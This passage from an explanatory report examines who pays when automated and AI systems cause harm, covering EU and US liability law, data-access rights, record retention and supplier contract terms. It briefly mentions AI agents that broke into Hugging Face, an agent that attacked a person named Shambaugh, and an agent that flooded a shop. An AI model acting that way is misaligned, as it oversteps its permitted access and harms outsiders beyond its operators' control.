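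Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects and the makers are not. The exemption might protect the makers of OpenClaw, the free agent software in Shambaugh's case, if they supply it non-commercially.

Under the GDPR, a developer or cloud host that acts as a subprocessor has more limited liability than the controller. Like any processor, it pays damages only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Article 28(4) makes the processor that hired a subprocessor fully liable to the controller for the subprocessor's failures. This protects the landlord more than the tenant, whose own claim still rests on Article 82. A developer that is a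 controller for its own use of people's data, such as training, has a controller's liability for that use.

A cloud host that only rents out servers has usually done nothing wrong when a screening system mixes up two people. It would be a more likely defendant if its poor security exposed their files. Product liability could also apply to a digital service that a product needs to work. If a cloud failure disabled a medical monitor and a patient died, the family might have a claim against the cloud provider.

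American law on model developers is less settled. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that OpenAI was not liable for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host. The journalist had recognised the error within about an hour and a half. Chang argues that the agency theory does not cover this case, because OpenAI had not taken over anyone's decision. Chang argues that, for the same reason, an employer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone cannot make the model's publisher its agent.

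Courts may be more open to product liability claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died to bring such claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI and against Google, which she alleged had made a component of the app. The companies later agreed to settle. Her son had used the app, so the case left open what a developer owes to people who don't use its product.

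### Who should answer first?

Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the operator that deploys it. If a company had to pay for its human writers' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace the writers with AI. The operator chose to use the system, can stop using it, and is usually the company the harmed person already knows. The Council of the European Union noted in a 2024 document about the AI Act that an operator's use of a system can also create risks the provider did not foresee.

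Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reach a similar result by comparing AI systems to dogs and their wild relatives. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because the trouble it causes is manageable and the city is responsible for it. A system that controls a car is more like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An openly released model with thousands of modified copies is a fox, whose creator would be liable only for malice or extreme carelessness, and dangerous systems with no accountable owner are wolves.

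Farrar cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf problem. Those agents belonged to OpenAI, which has a legal department and plenty of money. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was far less dangerous, but nobody could name its owner. The wolf comparison is therefore most useful once the owner has been identified, which is the difficult part for many outsiders.

If the operator must answer first, a lawsuit against a small landlord may do little to prevent the next mistake, because the landlord cannot inspect the screening company's instructions or retrain the model. Supporters of developer liability want the company that can fix the fault to pay. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people blame the manufacturer.

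Chang expects vendors to object that such liability would paralyse the software industry, and replies that staffing agencies have faced it for decades without collapsing. The comparison is limited because one flaw in Workday's software could cost the company far more than any staffing agency's mistake. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that the proposed classes could include millions of applicants. But a flaw on that scale also harms far more people, and only the vendor can correct it for all of them at once.

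In research that Mozilla published in 2025, Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility where a claimant can show fault. Claimants would have easier rules of proof and better access to evidence. In some cases, stricter liability would apply and claimants would not need to show fault.

Joint liability would suit outsiders best, but it can be unfair to an operator that pays the full amount and then has to pursue a much larger vendor. That risk depends heavily on the contract between them. Still, the operator is better placed than the outsider to pursue the vendor, because it at least knows the vendor's name. Joint liability would not help where every company in the chain has a complete defence, or where the law does not recognise the loss.

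### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Its preamble, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)496* (2022), mentions harm to equal treatment, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission updated the draft in July 2024 to match the finished AI Act, in a note titled *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

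The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Van Sparrentak asked for a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which have not yet taken effect.

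Kokalari has a point about timing, since nobody can yet judge rules that start in December 2027, but those rules will not compensate anyone. Members are also less clearly divided by party than the debate suggested. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, lists Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the centre-right and had been responsible for the withdrawn proposal in Parliament.

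Bringing back the old text would help only some people harmed by automated decisions, because it would leave national law to decide which losses count. A shop in a country whose law does not compensate strangers for lost sales would still have no claim. Van Sparrentak's idea of covering tests is closer to what happened in 2026. The Product Liability Directive applies to products on the EU market or in use there, and an experiment inside an American laboratory may not meet either condition.

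### Whom can the refused tenant sue?

If the woman who lost a flat because someone with the same name had been evicted lives in the EU, her best claim is against the landlord under the GDPR, because the landlord used inaccurate data about her without checking the full file. She could also sue the screening vendor. It would be liable in the same way if the court treated it as a controller; otherwise it would be liable only for breaching the duties the GDPR places on processors. If both are responsible, she can claim the whole amount from either.

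She could claim for distress and for the extra rent on another flat, but she would have to show that the landlord would probably have accepted her without the error. The Product Liability Directive would not cover the extra rent. She would have a discrimination claim only if the refusal was linked to a characteristic such as her ethnic origin, for instance because the vendor's name matching made more mistakes with some groups than with others. A claim against the model developer is unlikely to succeed unless the developer broke a duty of its own, and a claim against the cloud host is even less likely to succeed.

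In the United States, the tenant should start with the vendor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her recover her actual losses if the vendor was careless about accuracy, and between $100 and $1,000 plus possible punitive damages if it broke the law wilfully. The 2021 case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* is encouraging for her because her report went to her landlord. TransUnion, a credit agency, had matched people by name alone to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses sue over the error, but not those whose files had stayed inside the agency.

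The landlord is harder to sue there. Most courts do not let individuals sue over a missing or incomplete refusal notice, so she probably could not claim damages because the two-line email left out the vendor's name. She may have no claim against the landlord at all unless there was discrimination. She does not need to know at the outset whether the vendor's search or the language model confused her with the other woman, because the vendor is responsible for the accuracy of the report it sold.

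## How can a claimant obtain the records that show what happened?

In the European Union, a claimant can start by requesting her personal data for free, and the company normally has to answer within a month. In the United States, she can also request some files, but she can get most of the useful records only through a lawsuit. In both places, the company that owes her an explanation often doesn't have the records needed to give one. Other companies in the supply chain have them and may delete them before she learns whom to ask.

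### Who holds each record

To reconstruct the refusal of the woman whose namesake had been evicted, an investigator would want most of these records:

| Record | What it could show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The details the landlord entered | Whether the name or income was wrong from the start | Landlord and vendor |
| The credit and court records found | Whether the search picked up the other woman's eviction | Vendor |
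| The instructions to the model | What the vendor told the model to do with doubtful matches | Vendor |
| The model's exact version | Whether an update changed its behaviour | Model developer, sometimes the vendor |
| The model's answer | Whether the model merged two people | Vendor, and for a short time perhaps the developer |
| The scoring rule and the cut-off | Why 38 led to "decline" | Vendor, and the landlord for the cut-off |
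| The record of who opened the file | Whether anyone checked the date of birth | Landlord and vendor |
| Server logs | When the system ran and whether it failed | Cloud host |

A saved copy of the model's answer is especially valuable. A language model's wording is usually partly random, so sending the same file to the same version again may produce a different summary. The developer may also have retired that version. An expert who has both the original file and the original answer can probably tell whether the mistake came from the vendor's search or from the model. The landlord may have only a score, without the file or the answer.

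### Access requests under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a controller whether it is using her personal data. If it is, she can get a copy and find out why the data is used, where it came from and who receives it. She doesn't have to give a reason for asking. The controller must respond within one month, but can take two more if the request is complex.

A privacy notice may describe the recipients only as "screening services", but an answer to an access request usually has to be more specific. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a controller must name the recipients to a person who asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is plainly unfounded or excessive. Recipients include processors, so the tenant can get the vendor's name by asking the landlord.

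The right to a copy applies whether or not a human made the decision. The copy should include the eviction record, because the vendor attached it to her. But the vendor may black out details about the other woman to protect her privacy, and those details could include the date of birth that would prove the mistake.

The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is narrower because it covers only the "solely" automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. A company that leaves the final decision to someone else can try to avoid providing this information, as the credit agency SCHUFA did.

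In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

The judges saw that this would leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not have the information. Partly for this reason, the judges treated the score itself as the decision where a lender relies on it heavily. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The company that calculated the score must then give the explanation.

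Under this reasoning, the duty in the tenant's case falls on the vendor, which has the file. She would have to show that the landlord relied heavily on the score, and the best evidence would be the landlord's other decisions, which she cannot see.

### What a company has to explain

The CJEU described what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation did not fit this result. The company gave her a score that showed very good credit and told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally.

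The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company had to make clear which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be an acceptable way to do this.

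This last method would suit the refused tenant well. If the vendor told her that her score would have been 81 without the eviction, she would see that something was wrong, because she has never been evicted. The method would help less with an error spread over many small factors. A vendor that uses a language model would also have to run the model again to get the comparison, so the new score might differ for reasons unrelated to the eviction.

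An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The other scores would have let her check whether Dun & Bradstreet was telling the truth. The CJEU's ruling does not give her such a list directly. If a company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did.

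So a company can't end the matter just by claiming a trade secret. But it can still force the person to go to an authority or a court, and many people will give up at that point. The Austrian customer persisted and still waited for years. A court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. That ruling became final, but the company gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. The CJEU answered the Austrian court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

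### The drivers who sued Uber and Ola

Access requests have sometimes exposed automated decisions that a company denied making. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, supported by a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, asked for their data and took the companies to court in Amsterdam. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud.

In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff had investigated before closing the accounts, and it rejected many other requests as too vague. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed this in April 2023. It found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing drivers, so Uber had to explain the dismissals. Ola had to explain how it used a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which affected the work a driver was offered. The court did not accept trade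 secrets as a sufficient reason to withhold this information.

Uber still did not comply fully. In October 2023 the district court ruled that it owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the explanation. Daily penalties like these give a company a financial reason to answer, and the Austrian case had none.

The two Dutch courts looked at the same dismissals and disagreed about whether a human had made them. An individual who receives a letter saying "our team reviewed your case" would find that claim hard to challenge. The drivers could compare their experiences because they worked for the same companies and had an organisation supporting them, whereas refused tenants rarely know one another.

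### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that a human makes with the help of software. It applies if an operator bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a system for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then clearly explain to her the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

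Probably no one can use the Article 86 right yet. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act from 2 August 2026 except where it sets another date, and it sets none for Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), also gave August 2026 as the starting date, though it predates the amendments. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments did not change any date they did not specifically address.

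But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An operator could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk systems, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to postpone Article 86.

The operator probably has the better argument, because the exemption for older systems would cover every system in use today unless its design changes significantly. Until a court decides, a person loses nothing by citing Article 86 in a request, but she should rely on the GDPR.

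Even after 2027, Article 86 will apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer federation, interprets this in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation is available. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 could still matter a good deal to people whose landlord or employer actually read the file, since the GDPR does not entitle them to an explanation of the system's logic.

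Article 86 places the duty to explain on the operator alone. A landlord can explain that the score was decisive but may be unable to say where it came from. The article also sets no deadline. BEUC wants official guidelines that would require operators to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse. The person could at least attach those reasons to a complaint.

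### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability cases

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers physical injuries and some other losses, lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The claimant must already have sued and must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can order disclosure only as far as it is necessary and proportionate. It must take trade secrets into account and can protect them, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which is important when the evidence is a million lines of log entries.

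The order applies only to the defendant. If the cyclist hit by a delivery robot sues the manufacturer, she cannot use the directive to get logs from a cloud host she has not sued, although national law may allow it. The defendant can also ask her for evidence, such as medical records.

Normally she has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In five situations the court presumes part of this for her:

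| What the court presumes | What has to be established | How it might apply to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The manufacturer does not hand over the robot's camera recordings |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The robot lacks an emergency stop that the law requires |
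| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The robot speeds up and drives into a cyclist waiting at a crossing |
| The causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The vision software often misses cyclists, and the robot hit one |
| A defect, the causal link, or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Experts cannot say why the software missed her, but the same model has hit other cyclists |

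The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most important for AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain a particular output. According to the directive's preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and courts may disagree about how much evidence that takes.

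Missing records can also count against the manufacturer. The preamble gives a product without the logging functions required by law as an example of a broken safety rule. This gives manufacturers a reason to build those functions in. It is less clear whether the example covers a company that deleted its product's logs after the minimum retention period required by law.

None of this helps someone who has lost only money or a flat. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems in other kinds of damages claims, in some cases before the person sued. Without it, people harmed by automated decisions depend on the GDPR and national rules of procedure, which in some countries give claimants very little access to the other side's documents.

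### Requests and lawsuits in the United States

A person who requests her file under the Fair Credit Reporting Act is entitled to nearly all the information in it, the sources of that information, and the names of those who recently obtained a report on her. But the reporting company does not have to include "risk scores", so the tenant might not see the score of 38 or learn how much the eviction had lowered it.

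Colorado's new law will also entitle people to some technical information if they ask after an adverse outcome. The system's version number is probably the most useful evidence, because a lawyer can quote it when asking the vendor or the developer for records. The right does not cover the log of the particular decision or the vendor's instructions to the model.

Getting the remaining records usually requires a lawsuit. In US federal court, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other that are relevant and proportionate to the case, and can subpoena companies outside it. This works better than the European rules when several companies are involved, because a tenant who sues only the screening vendor can still request records from the landlord, the model developer and the cloud host. People in Europe can sometimes use American courts too, since these may order companies in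 the United States to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit.

The job applicants suing Workday got an important record in this way, a list of customers that they could not have compiled themselves. Workday had argued that the age-discrimination collective should exclude people screened with HiredScore, a product it had bought after the lawsuit began. In July 2025 the judge disagreed and ordered Workday to produce a list of the customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features. The order's immediate purpose was to determine who belonged to the collective.

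The list could show an applicant that an employer she had applied to used the features, but not that the software had scored her. To show that, she would need the record of her own application. A claimant without evidence may also lose before discovery starts. The applicants obtained the order only because their case had survived Workday's attempts to have it dismissed, and they obtained it more than two years after Derek Mobley first sued.

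Discovery can help even when the claimant doesn't know who ran the system. She can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to let her subpoena a company that knows the name. The shop flooded by an AI agent could try this with the cloud host whose address appears in the shop's traffic records. Federal privacy law may prevent some hosts from handing over the contents of a customer's messages in a civil case, but it generally allows them to reveal who the customer is. The legal costs would be hard to justify if the shop lost only a single day's sales.

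### How long companies keep the records

Retention rules vary widely, and some were written with paper files in mind.

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | At least six months |
| Technical documents under the AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market |
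| US credit applications | Lender | Usually 25 months |
| US hiring records | Private employer | Usually one year, longer once someone files a discrimination charge |
| Californian hiring records, including data from automated systems | Employer | Four years |
| Text sent through OpenAI's interface for businesses, under its 2025 policy | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default |

Under the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, authorities can request the logs and technical documents, but an injured person has no such right. For most systems, the Act also doesn't specify what the log must contain, so it may record that the system ran but not what the model answered. Until December 2027, these rules set no minimum period for keeping logs. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, which generally protects people's privacy but can hurt someone who later has to prove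 a mistake.

Six months is short compared with the time a claimant needs. Suppose a tenant loses a flat because of a new system that the AI Act covers, and every company uses the full time it has:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The vendor's system scores her, and the landlord refuses her |
| 1 March | She begins to suspect software and sends the landlord an access request |
| 1 June | The landlord answers after the longest permitted extension and names the vendor |
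| 5 June | She sends the vendor a request |
| 10 July | The six-month minimum for the log ends |
| 5 September | The vendor's extended deadline ends |

A vendor that received her request in June should not delete her data to avoid answering it. But an automatic routine may still delete the data while her letter sits in someone's inbox. If the landlord had answered six weeks later, the vendor could have deleted the log before receiving her request.

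A complaint to an authority can take far longer. The woman in the CJEU's SCHUFA case complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse on 18 October 2018. A log made that day and kept for six months would have been deleted in April 2019. The authority rejected her complaint on 3 June 2020, and the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023. By then, SCHUFA said, it had erased the disputed score. She had asked SCHUFA to erase data she considered wrong. That is a sensible request, but anyone who may later sue should get a copy of the data first.

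Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs their data for a legal claim can require the controller to keep it, even if the controller no longer needs it. Article 19 requires the controller to tell the companies it has shared the data with about the request, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The tenant could therefore include this request in her first letter to the landlord, who would have to pass it on to the vendor even though she does not yet know the vendor's name. The request would cover her personal data, but probably not the old version of the model.

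In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to preserve the relevant evidence, so a letter announcing a claim can stop deletion. If the company loses electronic records anyway, a federal court can order measures to make up for the loss, but it can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before the letter arrives usually brings no penalty. A court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order was requested by news publishers suing over copyright, who knew from the beginning which company to sue. The duty to keep new logs lasted until September.

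## What do the contracts between the companies change?

A contract between a landlord and a screening company generally cannot take away the tenant's legal claims, because she never agreed to it. But companies use these contracts to settle who ultimately pays for a mistake and who must help resolve it. The terms also affect which company has a financial reason to prevent future mistakes. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, such as lawsuits by outsiders.

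### Who ends up paying the tenant?

Suppose a court orders the landlord to pay the tenant €200,000, which is far more than a lost flat would normally bring. The vendor's contract caps its liability to the landlord at €30,000, and the model developer's contract caps its liability to the vendor at €10,000. If each company recovers as much as its contract allows, they divide the loss like this:

| Company | Pays | Recovers | Final loss |
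|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | €200,000 to the tenant | €30,000 from the vendor | €170,000 |
| Vendor | €30,000 to the landlord | €10,000 from the developer | €20,000 |
| Model developer | €10,000 to the vendor | Nothing | €10,000 |

This division depends little on fault. If the vendor was three-quarters responsible, the landlord could normally reclaim €150,000 from it under the GDPR, but the cap could reduce that to €30,000.

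The landlord may not get even the capped amount, because it still has to show that the vendor broke the contract or owes it money for some other legal reason. That is difficult if the vendor never promised accurate reports.

Now suppose the landlord has only €50,000. If the tenant can claim only from the landlord, she is €150,000 short. The landlord might collect €30,000 from the vendor, but even if all of that reached her, she would have €80,000. If the landlord is bankrupt, its other creditors may take part of the money.

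If the law makes the vendor liable for the whole loss, she can collect the missing €150,000 directly from it, because the cap in the landlord's contract does not bind her. The vendor could then recover at most €10,000 from the developer and would bear the other €140,000 itself. She should sue both the landlord and the vendor from the start if she can, because a judgment against the landlord generally doesn't bind the vendor, and the deadline for suing the vendor may pass while she waits for the landlord to pay.

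### The standard terms of three large suppliers

Many vendors build their products on other companies' services, under standard terms that anyone can read. Among model developers, Anthropic publishes its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and OpenAI issued a services agreement in May 2025. Amazon's cloud hosting business, AWS, publishes a general customer agreement (AWS 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | AWS |
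|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None, though the service must match its documentation | None |
| Liability cap | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The same, counting only the services involved |
| Outsiders' claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
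| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Claims about the customer's data, or about uses that break certain rules | Claims about the customer's product or data, or about uses that break the agreement | Any claim about the customer's use of the service |
| Does the cap apply to indemnities? | No | No | No |

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that a newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still gives the cap as twelve months of payments.

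All three suppliers promise to defend their customers against claims that the service infringes a copyright or similar right. None promises to defend them against claims from people who wrongly lose a flat or a job. In the tenant's case, the indemnities therefore mostly protect the developer and the cloud host. If she sued OpenAI over the screening product and won, the 2025 agreement would require the vendor to reimburse OpenAI in full. If the vendor sued OpenAI over the same mistake, the agreement would normally cap the amount the vendor could recover.

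Anthropic asks less of its customers. A vendor would have to cover a claim about data it had supplied, such as the other woman's eviction record, except for any part of the claim that arose from Anthropic's violation of the law.

These indemnities can also change whom the tenant negotiates with. The company that promises to pay usually controls the defence and any settlement, so a tenant who sues the developer may have to deal with the vendor's lawyers. AWS also charges customers for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas in such cases. If the owner of the small shop flooded by an AI agent subpoenaed AWS for the operator's name, the operator could have to pay for the search.

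Some customers get better terms than a start-up that accepts the standard agreement online. In April 2026 the US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement that doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. This is partly because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities. The version also removes the liability cap for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence.

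Suppliers have also begun to write terms for AI agents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what their agents do on their behalf and must supervise them as the task requires. ConductAtlas dates these terms to 30 September. The terms could help OpenAI in a dispute with a user, but they contain no promise to the shop and do not stop it from suing OpenAI.

### Rules that outsiders cannot enforce

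Developers and cloud companies restrict what customers may do with their systems. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing, jobs or credit without human review. In October 2026 Google Cloud extended its restrictions, including a ban on high-risk activities, to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

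A vendor that uses a model through a cloud company may have to follow several sets of rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists separate terms from the companies that supply the models. AWS (2025) also has its own policy, which forbids customers from using its AI services to violate others' privacy.

Outsiders probably cannot enforce these rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly gives third parties no rights. Anthropic's terms have no such clause, but in most legal systems an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give her that right. The tenant could report the vendor's breach to the developer, which could then suspend the vendor's account. That might protect later applicants, but it would not get her a flat or any money.

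It is also unclear how often suppliers check. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies selling AI as a service typically made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended to do.

The contracts contain little about reporting harm. Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to tell them about a compromised account, but not about an injury to an outsider. The 2025 agreement allows but does not require OpenAI to share information about abusive content after it suspends or cuts off a customer, if this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party.

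### What the public documents reveal

For the tenant, the most useful public document may be the vendor's list of subprocessors, the other companies it uses to handle personal data. The GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's permission before adding a subprocessor, and to tell the controller about changes if that permission is general. Many software companies do this by publishing a list with each subprocessor's name, location and task. Such a list could show that the screening vendor sends data to a particular model developer and cloud host.

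The list would not show that either company handled her application. A vendor may use several models, and its list may have changed since the refusal, so she should save a dated copy. If there is no public list, she can ask the landlord. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that controllers should have the names and contact details of all their processors and subprocessors readily available, but the opinion does not oblige the landlord to publish them.

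The lists are much less useful to someone who starts with the model developer and tries to identify its customer. The shop might suspect that an agent runs on a certain model, but developers don't generally publish complete customer lists. Anthropic may name its business customers unless they opt out. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids either party to make public statements about their relationship without permission, so a vendor may need OpenAI's consent before advertising which model it uses. This restriction doesn't justify refusing an individual's legal request for the names of those who received her data.

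Some data contracts give outsiders rights. When a company sends personal data out of the EU, it often relies on standard clauses written by the European Commission. The person the data is about can generally ask for a free copy of the clauses, with trade secrets removed if necessary. She can also enforce many of them herself and claim compensation under them. A company may not need the clauses to send data to an American firm certified under the EU–US data privacy agreement, so she should first ask which arrangement it used.

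Standard terms show what a supplier offers by default, but not the price, the size of the cap in money or what a large customer negotiated. Disputes between the companies may also stay private, because Anthropic and OpenAI generally send disputes with business customers to arbitration. The tenant does not have to arbitrate under a contract she never signed, but she might never learn that the landlord's supplier and its model developer had already argued over who caused the error.

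### Duties to cooperate

Contracts can also help an outsider by requiring the companies to work together. Under the GDPR, a processor's contract must oblige it to help the controller answer people's requests for their data. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, except for some free and open-source components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

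The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI go further, because they require the supplier to help the public body explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular decision. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, with a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. If a city bought benefits software on these terms, an official who refused someone's claim could not simply say that only the supplier understood the software's score.

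The clauses are voluntary and were not written for private landlords or employers. They also don't settle liability, which is left to the buyer and supplier to agree elsewhere in the contract. A supplier could accept every duty to explain and still cap what it pays for a wrong decision at one year's fees.

### Legal limits on shifting liability

Colorado's new law on automated decisions voids some indemnities. Under the Colorado General Assembly's Senate Bill 26-189, neither an operator nor a developer (which in Colorado includes a vendor) can make the other pay for its own violations of the state's anti-discrimination laws. For example, a landlord's promise to cover a vendor's liability for the vendor's own discriminatory scoring would be void. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises companies to look for such terms in their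 contracts before the law takes effect in January 2027.

A developer that supplied the required documentation can keep its protection if the operator used the system in a way the developer had not intended or marketed. Insurance is unaffected.

Colorado's law voids indemnification clauses only as they apply to liability for discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, makes the ban sound broader by saying that the law voids indemnification clauses. An ordinary cap on liability is probably still valid, because the law doesn't restrict other commercial terms, though someone could argue that a very low cap has the same effect as an indemnity. The ban would not help the refused tenant unless she could show discrimination.

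If she could show that, the law's rule for dividing fault might matter more to her. Courts must divide fault between the operator and the developer according to how much each contributed, and the law creates no new joint liability. Suppose her loss is $200,000 and the vendor is three-quarters at fault. She might get only $50,000 from the landlord, however rich it is, and would have to claim the other $150,000 from the vendor. The cap would then matter much less, because the landlord would not be paying the vendor's share. But if she never found out who the vendor was, she would lose three-quarters of her compensation.

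Goodwin expects the ban to encourage both sides to test their systems, since neither can shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. That is plausible, but the law doesn't apply yet.

Federal courts have also restricted attempts to pass on the cost of discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected a property company's attempt to recover from its architect the full cost of breaking federal housing and disability law. An owner who could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. A landlord that tried to recover everything from a screening vendor could face the same objection. In employment, Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that cases like the one against Workday will lead to disputes over indemnities and to claims against the employers that used the software.

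Other limits apply to contracts in general:

- In California, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled that this also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. Anthropic and OpenAI choose Californian law for most customers outside Europe.
- In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other limits in standard terms have to be reasonable.
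- German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between two businesses.
- Contracts cannot reduce an injured person's claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but a manufacturer may agree not to reclaim its payment from a small software company that supplied a defective component.

Apart from those in the Product Liability Directive, these limits mostly help the companies recover money from each other. They help the tenant indirectly if the landlord needs the vendor's money to pay her.

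### Insurance that leaves out AI

If the landlord in the example had liability insurance that covered the claim, the tenant might receive the full €200,000 even though the landlord had only €50,000. But since 2025 some insurers have been trying to exclude claims involving AI from their policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

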